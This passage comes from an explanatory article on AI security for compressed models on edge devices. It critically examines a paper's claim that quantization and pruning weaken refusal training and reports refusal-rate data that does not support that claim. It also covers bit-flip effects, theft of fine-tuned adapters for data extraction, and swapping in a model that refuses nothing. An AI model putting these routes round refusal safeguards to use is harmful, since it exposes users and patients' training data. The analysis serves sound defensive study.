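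| Case | What attackers could reach or change | Was the model itself involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Verkada | Live video, audio, addresses and Wi-Fi credentials | No |
| Ten llama.cpp flaws | The memory of the program running the model | No, the flaws were in the program |
| Crafted llama.cpp files | The program that loads the model | Only as the carrier of the attack |
| NemoClaw | Instructions given to the model | Yes, but not its learned parameters |
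| GPU bit flip | Data in the GPU's memory | Yes, its accuracy collapsed |

Only the Verkada case was a known criminal breach. The others are vulnerabilities or demonstrations.

### Compressed language models

Operators often fit language models into small devices by using quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so a parameter of 0.27 might be rounded to 0.3. A model with 3.8 billion parameters needs 7.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 1.9 gigabytes at 4 bits.

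*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression can weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Rounding errors may build up across layers and combine with an attacker's changes to the input. Pruning, which removes parameters that seem unimportant, may remove some that refusals depend on, because those parameters contribute little to ordinary text.

They tested quantization on six small models with ten harmful prompts each:

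| Model | Refused before compression | Refused at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 90% | 90% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% (already at 4 bits) | 80% |

These results don't support the argument. Among the five models whose precision changed, the average refusal rate rose from 78 to 80 percent. Each change in the table is a difference of one prompt, which could easily be chance. A model that refuses nine of ten prompts could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. Huang and colleagues treat Phi-3.5-mini as an example of compression disabling safety, but it refused more requests after compression than before.

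The choice of model mattered far more than the number of bits. The test doesn't rule out damage from stronger compression or from prompts designed to exploit it, and it didn't cover pruning. The test also ran on a cloud GPU, where four of the five compressed models became slower, so the speeds may not apply to edge devices.

Huang and colleagues also argue that 4-bit parameters are more vulnerable to flipped bits because one flip can reverse a parameter's sign, while a flip in the fractional part of a 32-bit number hardly changes its value. But a flip in the exponent, which sets a number's size, can multiply a parameter by 65,536 in the common 16-bit format, whereas a 4-bit parameter always stays within its small range. Quantization may therefore make small errors more harmful while limiting the largest ones.

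Their concern about adapters is more convincing, although they didn't test it. Anyone can download the open model that a clinic's assistant is based on, so an attacker gains nothing by stealing it. But the adapter, a file of a few megabytes, contains what the model learned from the clinic's own records. A thief could use it to test whether a particular record was in the training data, or try to make the model repeat text it memorized. Models are more likely to memorize text when the local dataset is small.

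Repeated fine-tuning on local data may also weaken a model's refusals, and Huang and colleagues suggest regularly repeating the original safety training. That would help against people who can only type prompts, but an attacker who controls the device's software can replace the model with one that refuses nothing.
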